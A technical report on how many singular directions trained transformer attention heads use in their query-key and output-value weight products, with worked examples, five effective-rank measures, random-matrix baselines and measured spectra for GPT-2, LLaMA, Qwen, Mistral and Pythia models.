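# Effective rank of query-key and output-value products in trained transformers

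## The two weight products of an attention head and their rank limit

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which attention heads move information between the words of a text. A head holds four matrices of trained numbers, which act only in pairs. The product of one pair sets which words the head draws on, and the product of the other sets what it copies from them. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions along which it acts. The architecture limits the rank of each product, usually to 64 or 128, in a space of several hundred to many thousand dimensions. Effective rank estimates how many of those directions matter in practice. Engineers care about it because unused directions use memory and computation. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, care because a head with few working directions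 would be much easier to describe.

### From tokens to heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), d is 768. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum at a token's position, which is also a vector of length d, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only through what they add to it.

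Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so information moves between positions only in the attention layers. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head works with vectors of length 64 (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*). This length is the head dimension, d_h.

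The residual stream at position i is a row vector x_i of d numbers. The head multiplies it by three matrices of size d by d_h to get a query x_i W_Q, a key x_i W_K and a value x_i W_V. The attention score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by √d_h. A softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights a_ij that sum to one; in a GPT-style model, j runs only over position i and the positions before it. The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix W_O, of size d_h by d, maps the average back to length d before the head adds it to the residual stream at i.

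Substituting the definitions removes the queries, keys and values altogether:

score_ij = x_i (W_Q W_K^T) x_j^T / √d_h

output_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j (W_V W_O)

In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the computation of an attention head using two d-by-d matrices, the query-key product W_Q W_K^T (QK) and the output-value product W_V W_O (OV). Textbook accounts obscure the OV product because they concatenate the results of all heads and multiply by a single large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives each head its own W_O and shows that the heads' outputs are added together.

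The practice of studying these products goes back to Elhage and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic. They present the algebra as largely known and their contribution as using it to reverse-engineer trained models. They worked with transformers that had at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. Nobody runs a model using the full products, because in GPT-2 small, multiplying by one takes six times as many operations as multiplying by its two thin factors in turn. The products are useful for analysis because they separate how a head sets its attention weights from what it does with the tokens it attends to, which the usual notation mixes. Elhage and colleagues propose running a model twice, recording every attention weight on the first pass and holding those weights fixed on the second. On the second pass, with layer normalization set aside, the output of an attention-only model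 is a linear function of its tokens. The QK products affect that function only through the recorded weights, while the OV products are part of it directly.

*Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, shows the split in a single-head model trained to output the largest number in a short list of integers between 0 and 63. With the position information added, QK gave higher scores to larger integers, and OV raised the output for whichever integer the head attended to. The split also has a drawback, because what a head copies from a word does not depend on which word attends to it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head which attends from "in" and from "at" back to "keep", so as to predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

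### Why the rank stops at the head dimension

When a row vector x is multiplied by W_Q W_K^T, W_Q reduces x to d_h numbers, which become the coefficients in a combination of the d_h rows of W_K^T. Every result is a combination of these same rows, so the results span at most d_h dimensions. The dimension of that span is the rank of the product, so the rank is at most d_h. The same argument applies to W_V W_O.

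In GPT-2 small, each product has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, built from 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 parameters. Its rank is at most 64, so at least 704 of the 768 input dimensions have no effect on its output. For example, two token vectors that differ only in the 704 dimensions perpendicular to the columns of W_Q produce the same query. W_K and W_V also each discard a 704-dimensional subspace, which generally differs from one matrix to another.

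The rank limit is the head dimension, which designers usually set by dividing the model's width evenly among the heads of a layer, here 768 / 12 = 64. Adding heads at a fixed width therefore lowers the limit for each head. Bias terms, which GPT-2 has and many newer models lack, do not raise it. Appending a constant 1 to every token vector absorbs a bias into the weights, which gives the factors one more row but leaves the inner dimension at 64.

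### Singular values, worked by hand

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into independent channels and gives each a strength. A toy head with d = 3 and d_h = 2 is enough to show it. Let W_Q have rows (3, 0), (4, 5), (0, 0), and let W_K have rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0). Their product M = W_Q W_K^T has rows

(3, 0, 0), (4, 5, 0), (0, 0, 0).

The decomposition of M starts from M^T M, which has rows (25, 20, 0), (20, 25, 0) and (0, 0, 0). This matrix multiplies the vector (1, 1, 0) by 45, (1, −1, 0) by 5 and (0, 0, 1) by 0. Scaled to length one, these three vectors are the right singular directions of M, and the square roots of the factors are its singular values: √45 ≈ 6.71, √5 ≈ 2.24 and 0. Applying M to each of the first two right directions and dividing by its singular value gives the matching left directions, (1, 3, 0)/√10 and (3, −1, 0)/√10. The third singular value must be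 zero because d_h is 2.

M is now the sum of two channels. All the nonzero entries are in the upper left two-by-two block. There, the stronger channel contributes rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5), and the weaker one contributes rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). They add up to the block's rows, (3, 0) and (4, 5).

When M is a query-key product, each channel adds a term to the attention score equal to the product of the singular value, the attending token's overlap with the left direction, and the attended token's overlap with the right direction. If the attending token is (1, 3, 0) and the attended token is (1, 1, 0), their overlaps with the stronger channel's directions are √10 and √2, so the term is √45 × √10 × √2 = 30. The weaker channel adds nothing because its left direction is perpendicular to the attending token. Changing the attending token to (1, 3, 7) leaves the score at 30 because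 both left directions are zero in the third coordinate. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares the two directions to a key and a lock that together admit a fixed amount to the score. The comparison fits because both tokens must match, but the amount varies with the strength of the match and is negative when one token points the opposite way.

For an output-value product, the left direction is what the head reads from the attended token, the right direction is what it writes into the residual stream, and the singular value is the gain between them. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) interprets the heads of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, in this way. If M were the OV product of the toy head, the token (1, 3, 0) would produce (15, 15, 0), which lies along the stronger right direction and is 6.71 times as long as the token's vector.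 Papers that write tokens as columns transpose this product, so their left and right directions for OV are swapped.

The singular value decomposition uniquely determines the singular values, but it determines the directions only where those values differ. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of their directions within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition. So when a head's singular values are all close together, the weights alone don't single out any one direction as special.

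### Why the product and not its factors

It would be simpler to decompose W_Q and W_K separately. The trouble is that the same head can have many different W_Q. Take any invertible d_h-by-d_h matrix A and replace W_Q by W_Q A and W_K by W_K A^-T, where A^-T is the transpose of the inverse. Then

(W_Q A)(W_K A^-T)^T = W_Q A A^-1 W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T,

and every attention score stays the same. The simplest case, which *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) uses, multiplies all queries by a constant and divides all keys by it. On the other side of the head, W_V A and A^-1 W_O do the same job, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) writes out. For GPT-2 small the freedom amounts to 64 × 64 = 4,096 of the 98,304 parameters behind each product, which leaves 94,208 that affect what the head computes. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and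 keys according to position in most current models, shrink the freedom on the query-key side to a rotation and a rescaling within each two-dimensional plane of the head, according to Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*.

In the toy head, W_Q has singular values 6.71 and 2.24, a ratio of three to one. If A is the inverse of the block with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the new W_Q has rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and two equal singular values, and the whole imbalance moves into W_K. Measuring only W_Q would therefore make the head look uneven in the first version and perfectly even in the second, though both versions compute the same scores for every input.

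Training removes part of this arbitrariness. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) observes that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favours one of the equivalent versions. For a fixed product, the sum of squared weights is smallest when each factor's singular values are the square roots of the product's, which gives a ratio of about 1.7 to one in the toy head. How close a model comes to that balance depends on its training, so the spectrum of W_Q (its list of singular values) describes the head only indirectly at best. The subspace spanned by the columns of W_Q is more reliable because A cannot change it. Yamagiwa and colleagues compare heads by such subspaces and discard the strengths. Measuring how strength is distributed requires the product itself, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats the two products as the canonical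 description of a head.

Transformers normalize the residual stream before each attention layer and then multiply each of its d coordinates by a trained gain. An analyst can fold this gain into W_Q, W_K and W_V or leave it out. Folding it in does not raise the products' rank limit of d_h, but it changes their singular values, so two measurements of the same head can differ for this reason alone.

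### What using the allowance could mean

Exact rank is not very informative about a trained head. Weights that start out random and change by small steps almost never produce a singular value of exactly zero, and a channel of strength one millionth counts as much towards the rank as the strongest one. The toy head has rank two, but its stronger channel accounts for 45 of the 50 units in the sum of squared singular values. Such a head can have an effective rank of two or little more than one, depending on the measure.

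The singular values of QK alone don't show how much each channel affects attention on real text. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) treats them as the capacity of the mechanism and separately measures how the scores spread out on real text. The two can differ because a strong channel has no effect on attention if every attended token overlaps equally with its right direction. The channel then adds the same number to all the scores for a given position, and the softmax cancels it. *SVD-Attention* (Sanyal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with an importance score that multiplies each singular value by a measure of how much tokens vary along both its left and right directions. But this score wrongly gives zero to a channel when the attending tokens all overlap equally with the left direction and the attended tokens differ along the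 right one. Such a channel still favours some attended tokens over others, in the same way for every query.

A direction may also be strong in the weights and active on text yet make no difference to the model's next-token prediction, and only removing the direction can reveal this. How many of its d_h available directions a trained head uses therefore depends on whether "using" a direction means that the head has weight along it, that text varies along it, or that predictions depend on it.

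## How effective rank is measured, and what a random head scores

A query-key or output-value product has at most d_h nonzero singular values, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ σ_{d_h}, and a measure of effective rank summarizes them as one number. Studies of attention heads use at least five such measures, and their values for the same head can differ more than thirtyfold. A reported effective rank is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the measure and the score of a random head of the same size.

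### Five measures

Three measures use the squared singular values, whose sum Σ σ_k² is the energy of the product:

stable rank = Σ σ_k² / σ_1²

participation ratio = (Σ σ_k²)² / Σ σ_k⁴

energy rank at 90% = the smallest r for which σ_1² + … + σ_r² ≥ 0.9 Σ σ_k²

The other two use the singular values unsquared:

pseudo-rank = r / d_h, with r the smallest number for which σ_1 + … + σ_r ≥ 0.95 Σ σ_k

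entropy rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k), with p_k = σ_k / Σ σ_j

The entropy rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a smooth replacement for the rank, which jumps between whole numbers and so doesn't work with gradient-based optimization. They prove that the entropy rank lies between 1 and the rank, and that it equals the rank only when all nonzero singular values are equal. Scaling the matrix, or rotating its inputs or outputs, changes neither the entropy rank nor the other four measures.

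Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial with examples from personality psychology, describes effective dimensionality as an equivalent number of dimensions with equal variance. Stable rank, participation ratio and entropy rank fit this description, since each equals n when a matrix has exactly n nonzero singular values, all equal. Energy rank and pseudo-rank give less because they stop counting at a threshold. For a head dimension of 64, both are highest when all 64 singular values are equal. In that case, 58 of them hold 90% of the energy, so the maximum energy rank at 90% is 58, and 61 hold 95% of the plain sum, so the maximum pseudo-rank is 61/64, or 0.95.

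Lee computes energy ranks at thresholds from 80% to 99% for query-key products and for attention scores on text. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) defines the pseudo-rank and applies it to query-key and output-value products. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reuses it on the open model OLMo-2-1B. The pseudo-rank formula divides by the number of singular values, which has to mean d_h, because also counting the 704 guaranteed zeros of a GPT-2 small head would cap its pseudo-rank at 0.08.

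*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a post on Angerami's research blog, divides the participation ratio of QK by d_h. It also reports an entropy, but computes it from the squared singular values, so its exponential is not Roy and Vetterli's entropy rank. Yamagiwa and colleagues use Roy and Vetterli's definition, but apply it to the four factors of each GPT-2 small head rather than to the products. The average entropy rank is close to 64, though some heads fall noticeably below it, especially in W_O.

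Some papers apply the same formulas to activations instead of weights. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) gives an energy rank at 90% of about 50 to 60 out of 128 for Qwen3-0.6B, but it measures stacks of query or key vectors that the model computed on text. That number describes how the vectors vary and can't be used as the effective rank of QK.

### One spectrum through all five

Take a head with one singular value of 10 and 63 singular values of 1. Its energy is 100 + 63 = 163.

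- The stable rank is 163 / 100 = 1.6.
- The participation ratio is 163² / (10,000 + 63) = 2.6.
- The energy rank at 90% is 48. The threshold is 146.7, of which the largest singular value supplies 100 and the next 47 supply the rest.
- The plain sum is 73, and 95% of it is 69.35. Reaching this takes the largest value and 60 others, so the pseudo-rank is 61/64.
- The entropy rank is 53. The largest p_k is 10/73, the others are 1/73, and the entropy is 3.975.

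This head's effective rank could correctly be reported as about 2 or as 61, because the measures raise the singular values to different powers. The largest singular value makes up 14% of the plain sum, 61% of the energy and 99% of the sum of fourth powers used in the participation ratio. The pseudo-rank is the same as for a head with 64 equal singular values, so it does not reflect the dominant direction. The energy rank also depends on the threshold, and for this head it is 1 at 60%, 32 at 80% and 48 at 90%. Computing the entropy from the squared singular values, as the Angerami post does, would give an effective rank of 9.7 instead of 53.

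Real matrices produce gaps of this size. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) measures GPT-2's attention weights after the softmax on texts of 1,024 tokens. The median stable rank is 1.18 and the median entropy rank is 314. The paper also builds a simplified version of each head by forming a diagonal matrix from the singular values of its scores, then applying the same mask and softmax. The simplified heads have a median stable rank of 27.5 and a median entropy rank of 95. The real attention weights are therefore much more concentrated than the simplified ones by stable rank, but much less concentrated by entropy rank.

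The best measure depends on the purpose. The energy rank can be used to decide how many directions to keep, because the discarded energy equals the total squared error in the entries of the product. The stable rank or the participation ratio is better for looking for a single dominant direction.

### Computing the spectrum cheaply

None of this requires the full d-by-d product. *spectral taxonomy of qk circuits in transformer models*, a LessWrong post, decomposes the two factors first, W_Q = U_Q S_Q V_Q^T and W_K = U_K S_K V_K^T. Substituting these gives

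W_Q W_K^T = U_Q (S_Q V_Q^T V_K S_K) U_K^T.

U_Q and U_K each have orthonormal columns, so they affect the singular directions of the product but not its singular values. The product therefore has the same nonzero singular values as the core in brackets, which is only d_h by d_h. In GPT-2 small, the core has 4,096 entries and the full product has 589,824. In Llama 3.1 405B, with d = 16,384 and d_h = 128, the core has 16,384 entries and the full product has 268 million.

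The method is exact. If the core has the singular value decomposition P Σ T^T, the singular directions of the full product are the columns of U_Q P and U_K T. Lee uses a QR factorization of the factors, which is faster and gives a core with the same singular values. For the output-value product, W_V replaces W_Q, and the transpose of W_O replaces W_K.

The participation ratio needs no decomposition at all. Let A = W_Q^T W_Q and B = W_K^T W_K, both d_h by d_h. The squared singular values of the product are the eigenvalues of AB, so

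Σ σ_k² = tr(AB) and Σ σ_k⁴ = tr(ABAB),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the toy head from the previous section, A has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), and B is the identity. The traces are 50 and 2,050, and the participation ratio is 50² / 2,050 = 1.22.

### The random baseline

Most models start training with random weights, so a random head is the natural point of comparison. *Small Singular Values Matter* uses random matrix theory as a zero-information hypothesis and takes departures from its predictions, among both the largest and the smallest singular values, as evidence of learning.

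A random head does not have a flat spectrum, however. The columns of a Gaussian matrix are only roughly perpendicular, and multiplying two such matrices compounds the unevenness. The following derivation of the participation ratio is original here. Let the entries of W_Q and W_K be independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. On average A is d times the identity, and so is B, so the expected energy is

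E tr(AB) = d_h d².

For the fourth powers, hold B fixed and average over W_Q:

E[ABA] = (d² + d) B + d tr(B) I.

Multiplying by B and taking the trace gives (d² + d) tr(B²) + d (tr B)². For large matrices tr(B) is close to d_h d, and tr(B²) is close to d_h d² (1 + d_h/d). Keeping the leading terms,

E tr(ABAB) ≈ d_h d⁴ (1 + d_h/d) + d_h² d³ = d_h d⁴ (1 + 2 d_h/d).

Dividing the squared energy by this result and then by d_h gives the baseline:

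participation ratio / d_h ≈ 1 / (1 + 2 d_h/d).

For GPT-2 small, the formula 1 / (1 + 2 d_h/d) gives 1 / (1 + 1/6) = 0.86, or 55 of 64 directions. For d = 2,048 and d_h = 64, it gives 0.94. The baseline has to be calculated for the product, because a single Gaussian factor would have d_h/d in place of 2 d_h/d, which gives 0.92 for GPT-2 small. The variance of the entries cancels, so the formula holds for any initial scale, and it also holds for random output-value products.

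The simulations in the Angerami post, run with d = 768 and d_h = 64, agree with this account. The spectrum of the random product is wider than the Marchenko–Pastur law, the standard result for one Gaussian matrix, and the participation ratio does not depend on the variance of the entries. An earlier post on the same blog, *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads*, uses that law to estimate the edges of the random spectrum, so its range is too narrow. Hayase, Collins and Karakida note the same distinction for square matrices in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, where the product of two Gaussian matrices follows a Fuss–Catalan law instead.

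The table compares the random head with the two spectra worked out above. The random head's values, except for the participation ratio, are estimates from large-matrix approximations. These estimates are also original to this report.

| Measure, for d_h = 64 | 64 equal values | Random head, d = 768 | One value of 10, 63 of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 64 | about 32 | 1.6 |
| Participation ratio | 64 | 55 | 2.6 |
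| Energy rank at 90% | 58 | about 51 | 48 |
| Values needed for 95% of the plain sum | 61 | about 60 | 61 |
| Entropy rank | 64 | about 63 | 53 |

In a model the size of GPT-2 small, a random head has a stable rank of 32, half the maximum, and an energy rank of 51, so neither score is evidence of compression. The baseline depends on the dimensions, and for d = 3,072 and d_h = 128, a random head's energy rank at 90% is about 107.

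A trained head that scores close to the baseline may still have learned a great deal, because training can rotate the singular directions towards useful features while hardly changing the singular values. Measures based only on the singular values cannot detect this rotation.

### Gains, biases and shared keys

All of these numbers assume that a head has one well-defined query-key product. In practice the analyst has to decide what belongs in it.

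The measured product should include the trained gains of the preceding normalization layer. Doubling one gain and halving the matching rows of W_Q, W_K and W_V leaves the model's output unchanged but alters the spectrum of W_Q W_K^T. The product G W_Q W_K^T G, where G is the diagonal matrix of gains, stays the same. Models such as GPT-2 also subtract the mean of each token vector before applying the gains, and the analyst can include that step in the product too.

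Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, folded in the gains by default when loading a model, until its developers dropped this behaviour in 2026. When they ranked links between GPT-2 small heads using a score that depends on singular values, only 16 of the top 60 links stayed in the top 60 after folding and centering. When they ranked links by subspace overlap instead, 57 of 60 stayed. The scores changed more for query and key weights than for value and output weights.

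Biases add terms to the score. With a query bias b_Q and a key bias b_K, the numerator of the score is

x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T + x_i W_Q b_K^T + b_Q W_K^T x_j^T + b_Q b_K^T.

The second and fourth terms are the same for every attended token j, so the softmax cancels them. The third term favors some tokens over others regardless of the query. Leaving out the biases loses this preference. Appending a constant 1 to each token, as Kobayashi and colleagues suggest, keeps it, but the spectrum then also includes the two terms that cancel. A large key bias could therefore produce a dominant singular value that has no effect on attention.

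In many recent models, several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. Each query head still has its own product, with rank at most d_h, and researchers usually compute it by repeating the shared key matrix for each query head, as *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* does for LLaMA and Mistral. The 1,024 heads Lee counts for Mistral-7B are also query heads. The model has only 256 key heads, so each key matrix appears in four products, and the 1,024 spectra are not independent.

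Measuring each head's product separately can also understate how many dimensions the shared keys need. Suppose two query heads share keys with 64 directions, and each head uses a different 32. Each product has rank 32, but the keys need all 64 dimensions. Stacking the group's products into one tall matrix and decomposing it would reveal this. Sanyal and colleagues leave the treatment of shared keys to future work.

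### Rotary position embeddings

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) divide the d_h coordinates of each query and key into d_h/2 planes, and each plane turns with position at its own speed, in the original design from one radian per token down to about a ten-thousandth of that. In the dot product only the difference between the two positions remains. For tokens at distance D, the score is

x_i (W_Q R_D W_K^T) x_j^T / √d_h,

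where R_D is the d_h-by-d_h rotation for that distance. A RoPE head therefore has a family of query-key products instead of a single one. As Sanyal and colleagues observe, W_Q W_K^T is the member for D = 0, which exactly describes only how a token attends to itself.

RoPE's rotation R_D acts between W_Q and W_K, so the query-key product still has rank at most d_h at every relative distance D. RoPE doesn't give the head any new input directions either, because each product depends on the attending token only through W_Q and on the attended token only through W_K.

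The singular values change with distance. Take a head with d_h = 2 whose factors both have a core with 3 and 1 on the diagonal. At D = 0 the product has singular values 9 and 1, and its participation ratio is 1.02. At a distance where the plane has turned by 90 degrees, the strong query direction lines up with the weak key direction, and the weak query direction with the strong key direction. Both singular values are then 3, and the participation ratio is 2. An effective rank computed at D = 0 can therefore be far from the one that applies a few tokens away. Computing it at other distances takes little compute, because the core simply becomes S_Q V_Q^T R_D V_K S_K. Rotating a Gaussian matrix gives another with the same distribution, so the baseline for a random head holds at every D.

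This affects comparisons between weights and scores. Lee computes the query-key spectra directly from the weights, which corresponds to D = 0, but computes the attention scores from rotated queries and keys. This mismatch could cause part of the gap between the two spectra in the RoPE models. GPT-2 does not use RoPE, so its gap must have another cause.

RoPE also restricts the freedom to replace W_Q by W_Q A and W_K by W_K A^-T. After this change, the product at distance D is

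W_Q A R_D A^-1 W_K^T.

If both factors have full rank, this equals the original product only when A R_D = R_D A. This condition must hold at every distance, so A must commute with all the rotations. Because the planes turn at different speeds, A cannot mix one plane with another, and within a plane it can only rotate and rescale. That leaves two free parameters per plane, so for d_h = 64, A has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. Rewriting W_Q and W_K in terms of the singular directions of their product usually violates this condition, so in a RoPE head it changes the scores even before anyone removes a direction. This complicates truncation experiments.

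### Normalized queries and keys

Some newer models, including Qwen3 and OLMo 2, also normalize the queries and keys themselves before computing scores. In Qwen3 this happens separately in each head, and the score becomes

x_i W_Q G_Q R_D G_K W_K^T x_j^T / (n_i m_j √d_h).

Here G_Q and G_K contain trained gains, and n_i and m_j are the root-mean-square sizes of the query and the key before normalization. The score is no longer bilinear (linear in each token when the other is held fixed), because doubling x_j doubles both the numerator and m_j, leaving the score unchanged.

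The rank limit still holds, because dividing the rows and columns of a score matrix by positive numbers cannot change its rank. The singular values become harder to interpret, since multiplying W_K by ten makes them all ten times larger but has no effect on attention. A token that overlaps strongly with a strong key direction also gets a long key, which the normalization shortens, so a large singular value overstates the influence of its direction. The query-key spectra that *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* reports for OLMo-2-1B have this problem, as do those in the LessWrong post for Qwen3. Qwen3's output-value products do not, because Qwen3 normalizes neither the values nor the output of the attention layer. OLMo 2 does normalize that output, summed over the heads, before adding it to the residual stream. Multiplying W_O by ten in every head of a layer therefore has no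 effect, and a large output-value singular value can likewise overstate the influence of its direction.

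## Singular value spectra of query-key products

Lee computed the spectrum of every query-key product in GPT-2 small and four newer models that use rotary embeddings: LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B, and Mistral-7B. The median GPT-2 head needs 49 of its 64 directions to hold 90% of its energy, and the median Mistral head needs 66 of its 128. GPT-2's spectra are almost as flat as those of random heads, but the other four models have much steeper ones. Lee nonetheless calls all these spectra flat and concludes that there is nothing to compress in the weights alone.

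### Five models and their random baselines

The study computes the singular values directly from W_Q and W_K, without any text, rotary embeddings or normalization gains. It covers 2,928 heads: 144 in GPT-2 small, 512 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, 672 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, 576 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 1,024 in Mistral-7B. The abstract instead gives a total of 5,888 key-value heads, which matches the count in Lee's 16-model companion paper, *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026). Because the four newer models share keys between query heads, the 2,928 products contain only 824 different key matrices.

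A fair comparison needs a random head with the same dimensions. Burda, Jarosz and colleagues (2010), in *Eigenvalues and Singular Values of Products of Rectangular Gaussian Random Matrices*, derived the exact distribution of singular values for such products in the limit of large matrices. For a query-key product it depends only on c = d_h/d. If the squared singular values are scaled to have mean 1, their density at λ is |Im z| / (πλ), where z is a complex root of the cubic equation

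(1 + z)(1 + cz)² = λz.

Multiplying the density by λ gives the energy at λ. Integrating both from the top of the spectrum down then gives the number of directions that hold 90% of the energy. The random values in the next two tables are original estimates calculated this way. In all five models, c is one divided by the number of query heads per layer.

| Model | d_h | c | Energy rank at 90%, trained median | Energy rank at 90%, random head | Trained / random |
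|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 64 | 1/12 | 49 | 51 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 1/32 | 38 | 54 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 1/24 | 75 | 107 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 1/16 | 70 | 105 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 1/32 | 66 | 109 | 0.61 |

The median trained head has a steeper spectrum than a random head in every model. The difference is about two directions in GPT-2 small and between 16 and 43 in the other four models. To show where the difference arises, the table gives the share of energy in the strongest directions, with the trained median first and the random head in brackets.

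| Model | Strongest direction | Strongest 10 | Strongest 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5% (3%) | 33% (26%) | 81% (78%) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 6% (2%) | 42% (22%) | 92% (72%) |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 4% (1%) | 25% (12%) | 66% (42%) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4% (1%) | 27% (13%) | 70% (45%) |
| Mistral-7B | 4% (1%) | 29% (11%) | 72% (41%) |

In a typical head, the strongest direction holds only 4% to 6% of the energy, two to four times its share in a random head. Most of the concentration builds up over the first few dozen directions, leaving less energy in the weakest ones. In Mistral-7B, the weakest 88 directions hold 28% of the energy, compared with 59% in a random head.

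### Larger models are further from random

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post still marked as work in progress, covers 14 models: four sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and eight sizes of Pythia. For GPT-2, it reports participation ratios close to the random baseline in most heads. The spectrum of head 6 in layer 7 closely follows the random one. Head 0 in layer 1 has several squared singular values far above the rest. Such outliers are most common in the earliest layers, although heads within a layer also differ a great deal.

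"Close to the baseline" slightly overstates the similarity to random heads. Treating Lee's median energy shares as the spectrum of one head gives a rough participation ratio of about 0.74 d_h for GPT-2 small, compared with 0.86 d_h for a random head. The post also gives a typical condition number of about 4 for GPT-2 heads, defined as the largest squared singular value divided by the smallest. Under that definition, Lee's medians imply a ratio of about 15 or more, because the strongest direction holds 5% of the energy and the weakest three together hold at most 1%. The square root of 15 is about 3.9, which suggests that the post's figure is a ratio of unsquared singular values. That ratio is about 2.3 for a random head. The post also places a turning point near layer 18 of a model with 12 layers, so at least one of its plots probably shows a larger GPT-2.

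Its comparison across models is more informative. Larger models have systematically lower participation ratios as a share of d_h, and the trend is clearest in Pythia, whose models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The random baseline moves in the opposite direction. When d_h is the model's width divided by its number of heads per layer, n, the baseline 1/(1 + 2 d_h/d) becomes 1/(1 + 2/n), which rises with the number of heads:

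| Heads per layer | Models | Random participation ratio / d_h |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Pythia-70M, Pythia-1B | 0.80 |
| 12 | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M | 0.86 |
| 16 | GPT-2 medium, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | 0.89 |
| 20 | GPT-2 large | 0.91 |
| 25 | GPT-2 XL | 0.93 |
| 32 | Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | 0.94 |
| 40 | Pythia-12B | 0.95 |

Larger models therefore depart from randomness more than the raw participation ratios suggest. Pythia-1B needs separate treatment because it has only eight heads per layer, each with 256 dimensions. It has the same baseline as Pythia-70M, so a low participation ratio in Pythia-1B is weaker evidence of learned concentration than the same ratio in Pythia-1.4B.

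Lee's models fit the same pattern. The rebuilt participation ratios fall from 0.74 in GPT-2 small to 0.56 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, 0.54 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, 0.50 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.47 in Mistral-7B, while the baselines of the last four lie between 0.89 and 0.94. These five models can't establish size as the cause, because GPT-2 small is also the oldest and the only one without rotary embeddings. Rotary embeddings alone might steepen a spectrum, because planes that rotate at different speeds suit different kinds of matching, and training could give them different strengths. Pythia is the better test of size, since its models share one design and all use rotary embeddings.

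The post reports much larger differences at the weak end of the spectrum. In GPT-2 medium and some Pythia models, condition numbers reach the millions. If these are ratios of squared singular values, the weakest direction is about a thousandth as strong as the strongest and contributes almost nothing to the score. In practice, such a head has fewer than d_h effective directions, although its exact rank is still d_h. The post does not establish whether these directions became negligible during training or are numerical artefacts.

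A spectrum can change considerably during training and still look random at the end. The next post in the series, *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads* (2026), follows all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B through about 154 checkpoints. Most heads collapse towards a few strong directions soon after training starts. Their stable ranks and spectral entropies usually reach a minimum before step 20,000, then partly recover at a rate that varies by head. If GPT-2 went through the same phases, its nearly random spectra are the result of a recovery and don't mean that training left the heads unchanged.

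The strongest direction can also change late in training. In head 0 of layer 12, the largest singular value peaks around step 30,000 and then shrinks while the second grows. When the two are nearly equal, both trends reverse. The two directions have either swapped ranks or mixed with each other, but the post tracks only the singular values, and distinguishing these cases would require the singular directions.

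### A family of spectral shapes

*spectral taxonomy of qk circuits in transformer models*, published in October 2025, looks for a common shape among the spectra. It covers the dense text models of four families, Qwen3, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, up to Llama 3.1 405B. For each head, the author divides the squared singular values by their mean and sorts them into a histogram with 24 bins. A clustering algorithm groups the heads into six classes by their histograms. The average histogram of each class closely follows a gamma distribution with shape parameter α and scale parameter θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between fit and data, which is zero for a perfect match, is typically between 0 and 0.1. The author knows of no explanation for the fit. The numbers of bins and classes were chosen to make the plots clear.

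The shape parameter translates directly into effective rank. A gamma distribution has mean αθ and mean square α(α + 1)θ², so the participation ratio is

participation ratio / d_h = α / (α + 1).

Dividing by the mean also fixes αθ at 1, leaving α as the only free parameter, so the taxonomy sorts heads mainly by how steep their spectra are. A random head has the same participation ratio as a gamma distribution with α = d/(2 d_h), which is 6 for GPT-2 small and 16 for LLaMA-3.2-1B.

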